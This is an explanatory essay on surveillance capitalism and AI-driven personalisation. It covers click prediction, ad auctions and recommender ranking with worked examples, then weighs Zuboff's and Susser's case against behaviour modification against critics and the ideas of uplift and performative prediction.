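# Surveillance capitalism and behaviour modification: the case against AI-driven personalisation

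## How personalised services predict their users, and the argument against them

Personalisation automatically selects or shapes content, offers or replies for one user, using data about that user and similar users. Social networks use it to order posts, search engines to choose advertisements, shops to suggest products, and chatbots to fit an answer to the person asking. Well-known critics such as Shoshana Zuboff and Daniel Susser argue that a firm able to predict what people will do can also find out where they are easily swayed, and use that to shape their behaviour. Other writers think this overstates the power of prediction, or that the critics have noticed a real wrong but misidentified where it lies. The dispute is partly ethical and partly technical, and much of the ethical part depends on what these systems can do.

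### From a log of behaviour to a ranked page

A personalised service logs each user's clicks, likes and purchases, along with much that people would hardly count as doing anything. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the company's public description of its ranking software, lists inputs such as how many seconds a user spent on status updates over the past 14 days and how many times in a week the user scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts. The logs also go back a long way. *RankUp* (2026) describes Tencent's advertising model for its messaging app Weixin, which learned from 18 months of records of how users interacted with advertisements and makes 32 kinds of prediction.

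From such logs engineers train a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values inside it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ML-DCN*, set out the version that Pinterest uses for advertisements. The quantity they want is the click-through rate:

CTR = P(click | impression)

Pinterest's model estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a user will click on an advertisement it has shown them. The model uses facts about the item (its past click rate, the advertiser's identity), facts about the user (a sequence of past actions, demographic details where Pinterest has them) and facts about the pair, such as how often the user has dealt with that advertiser before. During training, the software compares the model's estimates with the logged outcomes of past showings and adjusts the model's values to reduce the error. This doesn't require a theory of why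 people click. An estimate of 5% means that about five in a hundred similar showings should end in a click, but it doesn't settle what any one person will do.

Ranking turns the estimates into a page. On Facebook, a light model first cuts the eligible posts down to about 500, heavier models predict how the user will respond to each, and the system puts the posts in order of a score. X, formerly Twitter, has published code that makes the arithmetic of such a score visible. Its model estimates, for one viewer and one post, the probability of a like, a reply, a repost, a block, a report and so on, and then adds these up with a weight on each:

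Score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Researchers complained to Engadget that the code X released early in 2026 left out much of what an outsider would need (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights on 13 August. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that release, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and −234 for a report.

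If the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 on those two actions. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and ranks above A. If the model also predicts a 0.1% chance that the viewer will report B, B's score falls by 0.234 and it drops below A. The weights multiply predictions about this viewer. JOPR corrects the popular misreading that they multiply the likes or reports a post has already collected.

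The probabilities come from data, but someone at the company chose the weights and so decided what the feed is for. A score based on likely actions also may not match what people would say they want. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which X's feed wrongly counted outrage as interest.

Firms use A/B tests to find out whether a new model beats the old one. They split users at random, give each group a different version, and compare what the groups do. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes one such test in a large advertising system. The engineers ran each user's identifier through a scrambling formula that put the person in one group and kept them there. Each group received 6% of the traffic for seven days. The new model drew 2.96% more clicks than its predecessor, and a reverse test a month after the launch confirmed the gain. At Pinterest,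 Li and colleagues measured a 1.89% relative rise in click-through rate from their own new design.

These experiments measure causal effects, since chance alone decided who saw which version, but the effects they measure are narrow. A 3% rise in clicks could come from advertisements that better matched what people already wanted or from ones that persuaded them to want something new, and we can't tell which from the number of clicks.

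### An advertising auction in numbers

Platforms make money from prediction most directly in the auctions that fill advertising space. Google runs one every time someone searches or visits a site that carries its advertisements. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click. An advertisement that nobody clicks earns the platform nothing, so platforms usually rank advertisements by the bid multiplied by the predicted click-through rate, rather than by the bid alone. *CTR Prediction on Alibaba's Taobao Advertising Dataset* (2025) explains that this gives the revenue they can expect from one showing.

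Take two advertisers competing for one place on one user's screen:

| | Bid per click | Predicted click probability | Expected value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser A | $2.00 | 1% | $0.020 |
| Advertiser B | $0.50 | 5% | $0.025 |

B wins, although A bid four times as much. If the platform had only a crude model that gave both advertisements the same 3% chance of a click, A would win, because its estimated revenue would be $0.060 against $0.015 for B. But this user's true chance of clicking on A is still 1%, so the platform would earn $0.020 on average. The better model brings in a quarter more from the same user and bids.

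That calculation assumes winners pay their full bid, but Google says the actual price is often less. In a common auction design, the winner pays the lowest price that would have kept first place. B would then pay $0.40 a click, which at a 5% click rate gives the platform an expected $0.020 per showing, just matching A's. With the crude model, A would win and pay $0.50 a click, which at its true click rate of 1% gives the platform $0.005 per showing. Under this pricing rule, the better model would earn the platform four times as much as the crude one.

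The figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and the real gap between a good model and its successor is far smaller. *EASformer* (2026) reports that in live tests on two services that rank apps, a new model raised revenue per thousand showings by 1.26% and 3.94%. But Meta says its auctions run billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, and at that volume a firm will pay many engineers to raise revenue by another 1%.

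Real auctions have more parts. Google also weighs the quality of the advertisement and the page behind it, along with the user's location, device and search terms, and it drops candidates whose expected click-through rate is too low, as Google's *The ad auction* sets out. Nor does the prediction have to stop at the click. Meta's *Bidding overview* tells advertisers that they can choose a goal such as app installations, and that the system will then deliver the advertisement to people likelier to install the app. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for advertisers who care about sales:

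Value of a showing = P(click) × P(purchase after the click) × predicted spending × λ

Here λ is a parameter that converts predicted sales into a bid. The platform uses this formula to estimate how much money a particular person is about to spend.

### Recommenders, trial and error, and chatbots

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user from a large collection by predicting how the user will respond to each. Facebook's Feed, X's "For You" page and the product suggestions in an online shop all use recommender systems.

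Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a reward (a number that represents success, such as a click), and shifts towards the actions that have earned more. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) applies a simple related method, Thompson sampling, to choosing among versions of an advertisement. The software keeps a range of plausible click rates for each version, draws one value at random from each range, and shows the version with the highest draw. It then narrows that version's range based on whether the user clicked. Versions with little data have wide ranges, so they still have a chance of being shown. Fuller forms of reinforcement learning also count rewards that arrive much later, which can depend on how an earlier action changed the user.

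A chatbot writes replies with a language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. *CADET* (2026) describes how LinkedIn now uses a transformer, the same broad family of model, to predict clicks on advertisements. A chatbot with memory saves details from earlier conversations, or searches those conversations, and feeds this information into the model when the user returns. Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among existing items, it can write something new for one person.

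### The argument in six premises

Zuboff, a social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, coined the name "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour for profit. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2020, she called Google's click-through rate the first globally successful "prediction product" and argued that firms build such products from behavioural surplus, the data left over once they have improved the service. Susser, a philosopher of technology, focuses more on the person choosing. His *Invisible Influence* (2019) starts with the cafeteria made famous by the behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, where diners tend to take whatever food is at eye level. The layout is a choice architecture, meaning the way options are selected, ordered and presented.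 Susser then imagines a cafeteria that rearranges itself for each person, which he calls an adaptive choice architecture, and points out that websites and apps already do this.

Neither of them lays the case out in numbered steps. Assembled from both, it runs as follows.

1. Knowledge: firms can predict what users do and where they are susceptible.
2. Incentive: firms profit from changing behaviour as well as from predicting it.
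3. Capability: personalisation can exploit the vulnerabilities of individuals.
4. Effect: this materially changes what people do.
5. Classification: such influence is manipulation.
6. Wrongness: it wrongs users or society.

The conclusion is that society should constrain personalisation of this kind.

The knowledge, incentive, capability and effect premises are empirical, and experiments, company accounts and internal documents can count for or against them. The classification premise is conceptual, and the wrongness premise is moral. The classification premise depends on what manipulation is, which on Susser's account is hidden influence on a person's decision-making. It also has an empirical part, because whether a given feed hides its influence is a question of fact, even if no fact settles whether hiding is what makes influence manipulative.

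The auction supports one half of the knowledge premise, that platforms can predict what users will do. They predict well enough to make money from small improvements. The other half, that they know where a person is susceptible, does not follow. A user with a predicted 5% chance of clicking may have been going to buy the product anyway, and the model can make that prediction without distinguishing such users from those the ad would persuade.

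The same auction illustrates the incentive premise. If B's chance of a click rises from 5% to 6%, the showing is worth $0.030 instead of $0.025. The platform gains the half cent whether it found a more willing user or made this one more willing. This gives platforms a motive to make users more willing, but it doesn't establish how often firms act on that motive or whether changing people costs less than finding the right ones.

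One of Susser's cases, which he takes from Marijn Sax and colleagues, illustrates all six premises. When the Garmin Connect fitness app detects that a user has walked less than usual, it shows a graph of the decline next to a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which is an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The app has recorded the user's bad day, somebody profits from a sale, and the offer arrives when the user may be feeling guilty about their health. The advertisement looks like advice, so it meets Susser's test for hidden influence, and he would say that it wrongs users by leading them to act for reasons they do not understand and therefore cannot endorse. He does not say how many people bought the programme.

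The same gap appears in his treatment of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that claimed to target voters by personality. He refers to "whatever extent these tactics were effective" but does not examine how effective they were. His paper does less to establish the effect premise than any of the other three empirical premises. The case does not depend entirely on this premise, because trying to manipulate someone may be wrong even when the attempt fails. But the larger claims, about lost welfare and damaged democracy, hold only if personalisation actually changed people's behaviour.

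The premises also leave open how strict the constraint should be. Susser argues for a strict one, in which firms disclose the purpose and mechanism of every adaptive choice architecture, designers sometimes make its workings visible even where that makes the product less smooth, and the law requires systems that "beyond any doubt" advance users' interests. Someone could accept all six premises and still find that legal standard too high, since few products of any kind would meet it, and a rule that removed feeds and suggestions people value would have its own drawbacks.

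## Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism

Zuboff's theory is the best-known account of why firms would profit from changing behaviour as well as predicting it. She starts from how firms make money and treats the technology as secondary. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) calls the underlying pattern a "logic of accumulation", meaning the largely unspoken assumptions about success that determine what a firm measures, whom it values and how it uses its tools. She thinks the same sensors and software could serve other ends under a different logic.

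She wrote that article as a commentary on two papers by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Varian listed four uses for computer records of transactions, all of which he considered improvements: extracting and analysing data, writing new kinds of contract, personalising services and running continuous experiments. A car lender, for instance, could prevent the car from starting if the borrower stopped paying. Varian saw this as a contract that no earlier lender could have enforced. Zuboff argued that it meant the end of contracts as people had known them, because a machine that compels performance leaves no room for trust or judgement. She developed the commentary into a history and an economic theory in her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) and an article published in 2022.

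### How Google found a surplus

In its first years Google logged people's searches but did little with the logs. Its engineers then worked out that the logs could improve the search engine. Zuboff calls this the "behavioural value reinvestment cycle", in which all the data people produced by searching was used to give them better results. No data was left over to sell, and the company had hardly any income.

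After the dot-com crash, investors pressed Google's founders to find revenue. Until then, advertisers had picked the search terms whose result pages would carry their advertisements. Google began using its logs to estimate what a user was likely to click, and matched advertisements to searches accordingly. Zuboff recounts in *What Is Surveillance Capitalism?* (2019) that revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, the year the company went public and outsiders first saw the figures. She credits the rise to the new use of behavioural data. Some of it must also have come from the growth of the web and of Google's audience, and the revenue figures don't separate these causes.

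The firm uses the behavioural surplus to make prediction products, which are estimates of what people will do. It sells them in what Zuboff calls behavioural futures markets, where the buyers are businesses with a stake in users' conduct. Zuboff describes the user of a free service as an input from which the firm makes the real product. She thinks the common saying that the user is the product is too weak, as The Intercept (2019) reported.

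Much of the surplus consists of things people don't know they are giving away. In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff mentions whether someone uses exclamation marks and how saturated the colours in their photographs are. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) quotes a 2003 Google patent application that describes working out a user's profile even where the user had left information out for privacy. She puts little weight on consent because nobody can knowingly agree to disclose what they don't know they are revealing.

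She also argues that Google habitually takes data first and stops only where somebody resists. Google photographed streets for Street View without asking householders' permission, and some of its cars also collected data from private wireless networks. The company eventually paid $7 million to settle a case brought by American states, a sum Zuboff regards as a small cost of doing business.

### From collecting data to steering people

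Zuboff derives two pressures from competition between firms that sell predictions. The first, the extraction imperative, is the pressure to collect more data, because models trained on more data predict better. It produces economies of scale. The second, the prediction imperative, is the pressure to collect more revealing data once every serious competitor has data in bulk.

Firms can seek economies of scope, which come from variety in the data. They can collect data more broadly, moving from web searches to cars, streets and kitchens, or in more depth, analysing voices, faces and posture for signs of mood and personality. When they exhaust this variety, they turn to economies of action, the gains from intervening to bring about the predicted outcome. Zuboff argues that a firm can forecast an action most reliably when it has helped to cause it.

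In 2022, Zuboff rearranged the scheme into four historical stages. Firms first turned behaviour into a commodity, then concentrated the computing power and expertise needed to learn from it, then began to steer behaviour remotely, and finally grew strong enough to dictate terms to governments. Her example of the last stage is Apple and Google's use of their control over phones during the pandemic. She argues that at each stage the firms also took over some function of government and harmed society in a new way. Economies of action belong to the third stage, and she thinks they would be impossible without the mass data collection of the first.

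Zuboff divides the methods of intervention into tuning, herding and conditioning. Tuning means influencing people with small, well-timed cues. Her example is a "buy" button that appears on a runner's phone as endorphins rise at the end of a run. Herding means arranging someone's surroundings so that one course of action becomes much easier than the others, or the only one left. A car that will not start until its driver has paid is a harsh example. Conditioning means rewarding an action so that people repeat it. A software engineer told Zuboff that his company sorted customers' behaviour into good and bad and devised "data pellets" to encourage the good. The term recalls the food pellets that psychologists give to laboratory animals.

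### Pokémon Go

Her main example is Pokémon Go, a game released in 2016 that uses a phone's location to lay a virtual map over real streets. Players walk around catching cartoon creatures and collecting supplies at real places called PokéStops. Its maker, Niantic, began as a unit inside Google. Within weeks the game had more daily users than Twitter and was making $1.6 million a day from in-app purchases in the United States alone, according to Jacobin's *The Profit in the PokéStop* (2016).

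Niantic also sold visits from its players. A business could pay to become a sponsored location, which gave players hunting creatures a reason to come to its door. Cape Breton Spectator (2019) quotes Zuboff listing restaurants, pizza shops, car service centres and bars among the sponsors, and calling the arrangement a behavioural futures market. *Play or Exploitation?* (Lamerichs, 2019) quotes a passage from the book in which Zuboff calls this "a game about a game", with the players as the unwitting board.

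The case illustrates economies of action well, because the firm earns money when people physically go somewhere. It fits the rest of the theory less well, because players in the same street see the same PokéStops. A pizza shop can therefore gain from the game without anyone predicting what a given player will do or knowing what that player is susceptible to. Niantic could steer a crowd by putting something desirable in a particular place, as a shopkeeper does with a window display. If this is surveillance capitalism at its most advanced, then shaping behaviour depends less on predicting it than Zuboff believes. "Herding" is also a strong word for this, since a player can collect the supplies and walk on without buying pizza.

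Saker and Schwartz interviewed 35 businesses that had paid for sponsored locations and found that the owners considered the advertising rewarding. This is evidence that the sponsorships were worth something to the businesses. The interviews don't show how many customers came because of the game, since some players would have eaten there anyway. To find out, Niantic would have to switch sponsorships on and off at random and count the visits.

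A later use of the game's data is closer to what Zuboff means by surplus. Ingram (2026) describes how the company Niantic Spatial now uses a database of real-world locations that players compiled as they played. The firm is using the data for a different purpose from the one players supplied them for. But the data describe places, and the firm doesn't need to predict anyone's behaviour to make money from them, so extraction can evidently be profitable without leading to prediction or control.

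### Instrumentarian power and the quarrel with Skinner

Zuboff calls the power that firms gain in this way "instrumentarian", meaning the ability to know and shape people's behaviour through networked devices for other people's ends. Critics often compare Google or Facebook to George Orwell's Big Brother, but she thinks the comparison misleads them about the kind of power these firms have.

Zuboff contrasts instrumentarian power with totalitarian power. A totalitarian state uses violence and terror to rule, tries to make its subjects believe its doctrine, and punishes them for their thoughts as well as their acts. Instrumentarian power has no doctrine and needs no violence. A firm that profits from a visit to a restaurant doesn't care about the visitor's politics or religion, or whether they enjoyed the meal, as long as they went and the visit left a record. Zuboff calls this attitude "radical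 indifference", and she calls the network of devices through which firms exercise the power "Big Other". People may not notice this power because a tool such as a free map may seem merely useful to them, whereas citizens of a police state usually know what to fear.

The distinction is useful, but Zuboff overstates how indifferent firms are to what people believe. A platform that sells political advertising has customers who care a great deal about users' beliefs, and Zuboff herself describes firms looking for signs of emotion and personality. Firms may have no use for a person's beliefs as such, but they have good reason to learn them when they help predict a click.

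Zuboff traces the outlook to B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who trained pigeons to peck at buttons by rewarding them. She met him in the 1970s as a graduate student at Harvard, and his way of looking at people fascinated her, according to Architexturez's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a review of her book. Skinner's radical behaviourism held that psychology should study observable behaviour and how rewards and punishments alter it. He believed that thoughts and intentions did not explain conduct, and he considered the idea of an autonomous inner person a relic.

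Zuboff draws heavily on B. F. Skinner. She uses his terms, conditioning and reinforcement, and believes that firms now have the instruments he lacked to observe and reward whole populations all day long. But she disagrees with him about what a person is. She holds that people have an inner life from which they can decide for themselves what to do, and that democracy depends on it. She therefore defends a "right to the future tense", meaning a person's right to decide their own future. She also distinguishes the firms' aim of getting people to spend from that of earlier behaviourists, who wanted people to conform to social norms.

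This leaves a tension in the theory. The more completely rewards and cues can govern people, the closer Skinner was to being right about them. But if people are as self-determining as Zuboff believes, the firms' methods should often fail. In *Big other* she partly answers this by quoting the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who said that the trouble with modern theories of behaviourism was not that they were wrong but that they could become true. On that view, people can lose their autonomy through lack of practice. This position is coherent, but it is also a prediction about how people change over many years, which neither Arendt's remark nor Zuboff's examples can confirm.

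### Does competition push firms to intervene?

Zuboff argues for the incentive premise in four steps. Business customers pay for certainty about what people will do. Collecting more and better data brings a firm closer to certainty but never all the way. Intervening in people's behaviour brings it closer still. A firm that only collects data will therefore lose to a rival that also intervenes.

The weak step is the third, and some arithmetic shows why. A standard measure of how uncertain an outcome remains, even for a forecaster who has the probability exactly right, is the expected squared error:

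Uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the person acts. In the auction example, the advertiser bid $0.50 for a click from a user with a 5% chance of clicking, so the uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the platform makes the user more willing to click and p rises to 6%, the uncertainty rises to 0.0564, which means the click is harder to predict.

| Chance of a click | Uncertainty | Value of the showing at $0.50 a click |
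|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | $0.005 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | $0.025 |
| 6% | 0.0564 | $0.030 |

A firm that sold certainty would do best to discourage users from clicking at all, because it could then predict their behaviour almost perfectly. No platform does this, because a user who is certain not to click is worth nothing to an advertiser. Since clicks and purchases are rare, making them more likely increases revenue but makes behaviour harder to predict, until their probability passes one half.

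Zuboff could reply that by certainty she means a dependable commercial result. She quotes a research director at Gartner, a business advisory firm, who expected connected devices to let companies move from guaranteeing performance to guaranteeing "outcomes". If customers pay for outcomes, companies have an incentive to intervene. But that incentive comes from selling results, so the competition to predict accurately is no longer part of the explanation. The incentive premise still holds in a simpler form, which is that anyone who gets paid when people act has a reason to make them act.

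The strength of that reason depends on what the buyer can check. If an advertiser pays the platform for every purchase that follows an advertisement, the platform can earn the money by persuading people or by showing the advertisement to people who were about to buy anyway. The second will often be easier, because it takes only a good prediction and annoys nobody. If the advertiser instead runs experiments and pays only for uplift, the increase in the chance of a purchase that the advertisement causes, the platform earns nothing from people who would have bought anyway and has to influence someone. Advertisers who pay only for uplift therefore give platforms a stronger motive to change behaviour than advertisers who pay for every purchase.

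Some firms have a direct motive to change their customers' behaviour even if they don't sell predictions. A motor insurer pays for its customers' crashes, so it gains when they brake more gently, and it can monitor their driving and reward them for doing so. Zuboff includes such "behavioural underwriting" among her examples. She seems right that such a firm will want to intervene, although the driver may well be glad of the result.

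Her other evidence comes largely from interviews with people who build these systems. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that the technology could make people do things, and that even if it worked on only 5% of them, those people had done something they otherwise would not have done. An engineer spoke of learning to write the music and then letting the music make people dance. These remarks are good evidence of what the builders intend but weak evidence that the systems work, since people in the trade have reason to think well of their own tools and the data scientist's 5% was hypothetical.

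### What firms collect and what advertisers buy

Zuboff's claim that platforms sell predictions is also doubtful. An advertiser in an auction typically never sees the platform's estimate of the chance of a click. It buys a place on a screen, or a click, and the platform uses the prediction itself. The term "futures market" fits poorly too, because a seller of wheat futures agrees to deliver at a later date for a price fixed now, while no platform promises that a particular person will click.

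The strongest defence of Zuboff's view is that some information about people does reach the buyers. In real-time bidding, a common way of selling advertising space, software broadcasts details of a user to many potential advertisers while the page loads. The industry sorts users with a list of nearly 400 categories, which Zuboff notes include "Incontinence" and "Panic/Anxiety Disorders". A firm that bids more for a user because of such a label is paying for an inference about that person. But the label describes the user and is not a forecast of anything in particular. For many sales, it would be more accurate to say that platforms use predictions to sell access to people. The incentive remains, because advertisers pay more for access to people who are more likely to respond.

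Behavioural surplus is harder to defend as a quantity. The definition requires us to say how much data a service needs for its own improvement and count the rest as surplus. But the same record of a click can improve both search results and advertising. The logs Google turned to advertising after 2001 were the ones it had been using to improve its search engine. In a personalised feed, the distinction between necessary and surplus data almost disappears, because predicting what users will respond to is a large part of the service. When Facebook records how long a person looked at status updates, the figure may help it both show posts the person enjoys and keep them scrolling past more advertisements.

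The idea still works if we define surplus by how data are used instead of by their amount. Data become surplus when a firm uses them for somebody else's ends, whether or not it also uses them for the user's. This definition keeps what Zuboff objects to, but it requires a judgement about purposes, which firms and users will dispute. A platform will argue, sometimes correctly, that a well-chosen advertisement is itself a service to the person who sees it.

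### Ordinary capitalism, monopoly and law

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, doubts that surveillance capitalism is a new economic order. In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), he argues that the theory is circular and that ordinary capitalism explains the same conduct. Zuboff invites the charge of circularity when she writes that the imperatives "can be induced" from the accumulation of surplus. If we infer an extraction imperative from the fact that firms extract data, we can't use that imperative to explain why they extract it. A simpler account would be that firms compete for profit, and that data became a cheap way to make it.

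A defender can point out that a theory of this kind is not circular if it predicts where the behaviour will and will not occur. Zuboff's early version predicts that firms that earn their money from advertisers will collect more data and steer people more than firms that earn it from users. Google's history is a rough test, because the company had the same founders and much the same technology before and after 2001, but its use of data changed when its source of income did. However, as Morozov would say, investors' demand for profit explains the change equally well. Zuboff also later made her theory harder to test. In 2019 she singled out Google and Facebook as "pure" surveillance capitalist firms, but by 2022 her list of giants also included Apple and Microsoft, which sell devices and software to users. If those firms behave in the same way, then how a firm earns its money matters less than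 she first proposed.

Her history has a related problem. She contrasts today's platforms with companies such as Ford and General Motors, which had to offer the public something in return because they depended on it for workers and customers. General Motors employed 735,000 people when its market value peaked in 1965, while Google, worth more than twice as much by the end of 2016, had never employed more than 75,000. She says the platforms turned people, as users, from ends into means. Yet Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, describes an earlier theory that Zuboff developed with James Maxmin, in which the big corporations of the twentieth century already saw the consumer merely as a means. If so, the break in 2001 was smaller than she now claims. The platforms also still depend on the public as users, since a search engine that people abandoned would have no data and no audience. Zuboff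 replies that people can't realistically leave, because they need these services for work, school and friendship.

That answer brings her close to Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) he argues that the big technology firms are powerful mainly because they dominate their markets. He doubts that they can persuade people nearly as well as they tell advertisers they can. A company that handles most of a country's searches influences what people know by choosing the first result, without needing any insight into their psychology. His remedy is to break up the big firms and let users take their data and contacts elsewhere.

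Zuboff accepts that the technology giants form an oligopoly, but she thinks competition law would leave the main problem untouched. If regulators split an advertising platform into five, each company would still make money by collecting data and selling users' responses. In her theory, competition drives firms to collect more intimate data and then to intervene in behaviour, so a break-up could make the problem worse. Doctorow hopes instead that competition would reward restraint. It would if users could see what a service does with their data and would switch because of it. If surveillance is invisible to them, a firm that gave it up would lose advertising income without gaining users.

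The wide sharing of user data provides some evidence for Zuboff's view. She cites a finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that Google, the largest company in real-time bidding, was sending data about users to 4,698 firms in the United States. Breaking up Google would not by itself stop the other firms from wanting the data. Monopoly also can't explain why small apps and fitness trackers behave as they do. Zuboff better explains why so many small firms copy the largest platforms, although Doctorow better explains why people put up with those platforms.

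In *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski faults Zuboff for neglecting law. Zuboff tends to describe the early internet as a lawless territory that firms invaded, but Kapczynski argues that the firms owe much of their power to legal protections. Courts enforced terms of service that users never read, trade-secret law kept the firms' models from public view, and American statute shielded platforms from liability for what their users posted. If she is right, legislators and courts can curb the firms' power by withdrawing these protections as well as by passing new laws.

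Zuboff partly answered this objection in 2022. She drew on the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who describes how all three branches of the American government favoured internet entrepreneurs in the 1990s. His account gives policy an active role, but she still calls the lack of obstructing law the keystone of the whole order. The Irish Council's comparison of the two continents gives some support to both positions. The Council estimated that real-time bidding exposes the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. Europe has much stricter data protection law. Other differences between the markets may explain part of the gap, but the figures are at least consistent with the view that legal rules can substantially reduce the practice without ending it.

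### From regulation towards abolition

Zuboff's proposals have hardened over time. In her 2019 article she compared users to nineteenth-century factory workers, who had to recognise their common interests before they could organise. She thought democracies could revise and oversee surveillance capitalism, and said only that societies "may even" outlaw it. By 2022 she had concluded that regulation could not work, because it accepts the collection of behavioural data and then tries to limit the consequences. She saw disinformation and political polarisation as late effects of that collection. She called for abolishing the secret mass extraction of human data and inventing a different basis for digital services.

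She still accepted partial measures. In a January 2023 interview reported in The Irish Times' *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie* (2023), she said she wanted the European Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, both passed the year before, to serve as stepping stones. She also asked for a right to sanctuary, since individuals can't realistically opt out on their own.

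The case for abolition relies heavily on Zuboff's claim that the stages form a chain, each making the next possible. Mass data collection may well be necessary for the kind of personal steering she describes, but it is not sufficient, and much of it never leads to steering, as with the Pokémon Go players' map. An abolitionist would also have to say which data a service may keep, which raises the problem of defining surplus again. A ban on collecting more than the service needs would let a personalised feed keep nearly all the data it has now. A ban on using data for anyone but the user would be much broader and would end most targeted advertising.

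Artificial intelligence has been part of Zuboff's theory from early on. She describes AI systems as the factories in which firms turn behavioural data into predictions, and cites Facebook's claim that its machine-learning platform took in trillions of data points a day and made more than 6 million predictions a second. In 2022 she added that a few firms control AI because their earlier extraction of behavioural data gave them the money and data to build it. She therefore objects to treating AI as a separate problem with its own experts and laws.

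In Zuboff's theory, who pays for an AI product determines whether it belongs to surveillance capitalism. A chatbot funded by subscriptions resembles Google's early search engine, which used people's data to serve them. One that chooses advertisements based on what people confide in it would fit her account exactly. She discussed a similar case in *Big other*. Varian had predicted that digital assistants would know what people wanted before they asked, and that people would share secrets with them as they do with a doctor or lawyer. Zuboff replied that doctors and lawyers face professional discipline and legal penalties if they misuse what they learn, and that Google faced nothing comparable.

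## How predicting behaviour turns into changing it

A model that is very good at finding people who are about to buy may be no use for persuading people who aren't. Zuboff's economies of action depend on persuasion, so her theory has to explain how firms' prediction systems could produce the influence she thinks they exert. Computer scientists have found several ways this can happen, some of which work even if nobody at the firm wants to influence anyone.

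### Predicting a purchase and causing one

Suppose a shop can show an advertisement to one of two people.

| | Chance of buying without the advertisement | Chance of buying with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| Buyer B | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

A model that predicts purchases picks A, who is far more likely to buy. A model of uplift picks B, because the advertisement raises B's chance of buying by five times as much. Uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

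Uplift = P(buys | sees the advertisement) − P(buys | does not see it)

If the shop shows the advertisement to a thousand people like A, about 910 will buy, but 900 of them would have bought anyway. If it shows the advertisement to a thousand people like B, only 150 will buy, but 50 of them will do so because of the advertisement. If the shop credits every purchase to the advertisement, the first campaign will look about six times as successful as the second, even though it produced a fifth as many extra sales.

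Uplift is much harder to estimate than the chance of a purchase, because the shop can't observe the same person both with and without the advertisement. It has to withhold the advertisement from some people at random and compare the groups. With a thousand people like A in each group, chance would typically move the gap by about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the effect. The shop would need roughly 15,500 people in each group for the effect to be three standard errors from zero. For people like B, a thousand in each group is more than enough.

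Nobody can click on an advertisement that never appeared, so the predicted chance of a click is also the uplift, meaning the amount by which showing the advertisement raises that chance. Purchases are different, because a person can click on an advertisement for something they had already decided to buy, and that click counts in full even though it adds nothing to sales.

The auction example did not settle the half of the knowledge premise that concerns susceptibility. Uplift is the closest thing to susceptibility that a firm can measure, but high uplift does not necessarily indicate a weakness. B may have wanted the product for years without knowing that anyone made it. An advertisement that informed B that the product existed could produce the same five-point uplift as one that exploited B's shame.

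### Predictions that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when its use changes the outcome it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. The bank's prediction therefore helps to fulfil itself. A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect, because drivers who hear that a road is quiet will move to it. Recommendations tend to fulfil themselves, because a video site puts what it expects a viewer to like at the top of the page, where the viewer is more likely to click on it.

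*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the worry that predictions change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true as long as the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

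Suppose 30% of a town would go to a festival if the organisers forecast that nobody would come, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises attendance by five points. A forecast of 40% would produce 50% attendance, but a forecast of 60% would produce 60%. The organisers would then look well informed, although half the crowd came because of the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes similar predictors in machine learning, which shape people's behaviour yet make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the outcomes. A firm's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether it has understood its users or changed their behaviour.

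### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the model's adjustable values and D(θ) for the pattern of behaviour that follows once the firm uses that model. Its performative risk is:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), for z drawn from D(θ)

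Here z is one person's features and behaviour, and the loss measures the prediction's error. The symbol θ appears in two places because the model determines both the prediction and the behaviour.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the behaviour it produces, so retraining on fresh data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models when each is judged on the behaviour it would produce.

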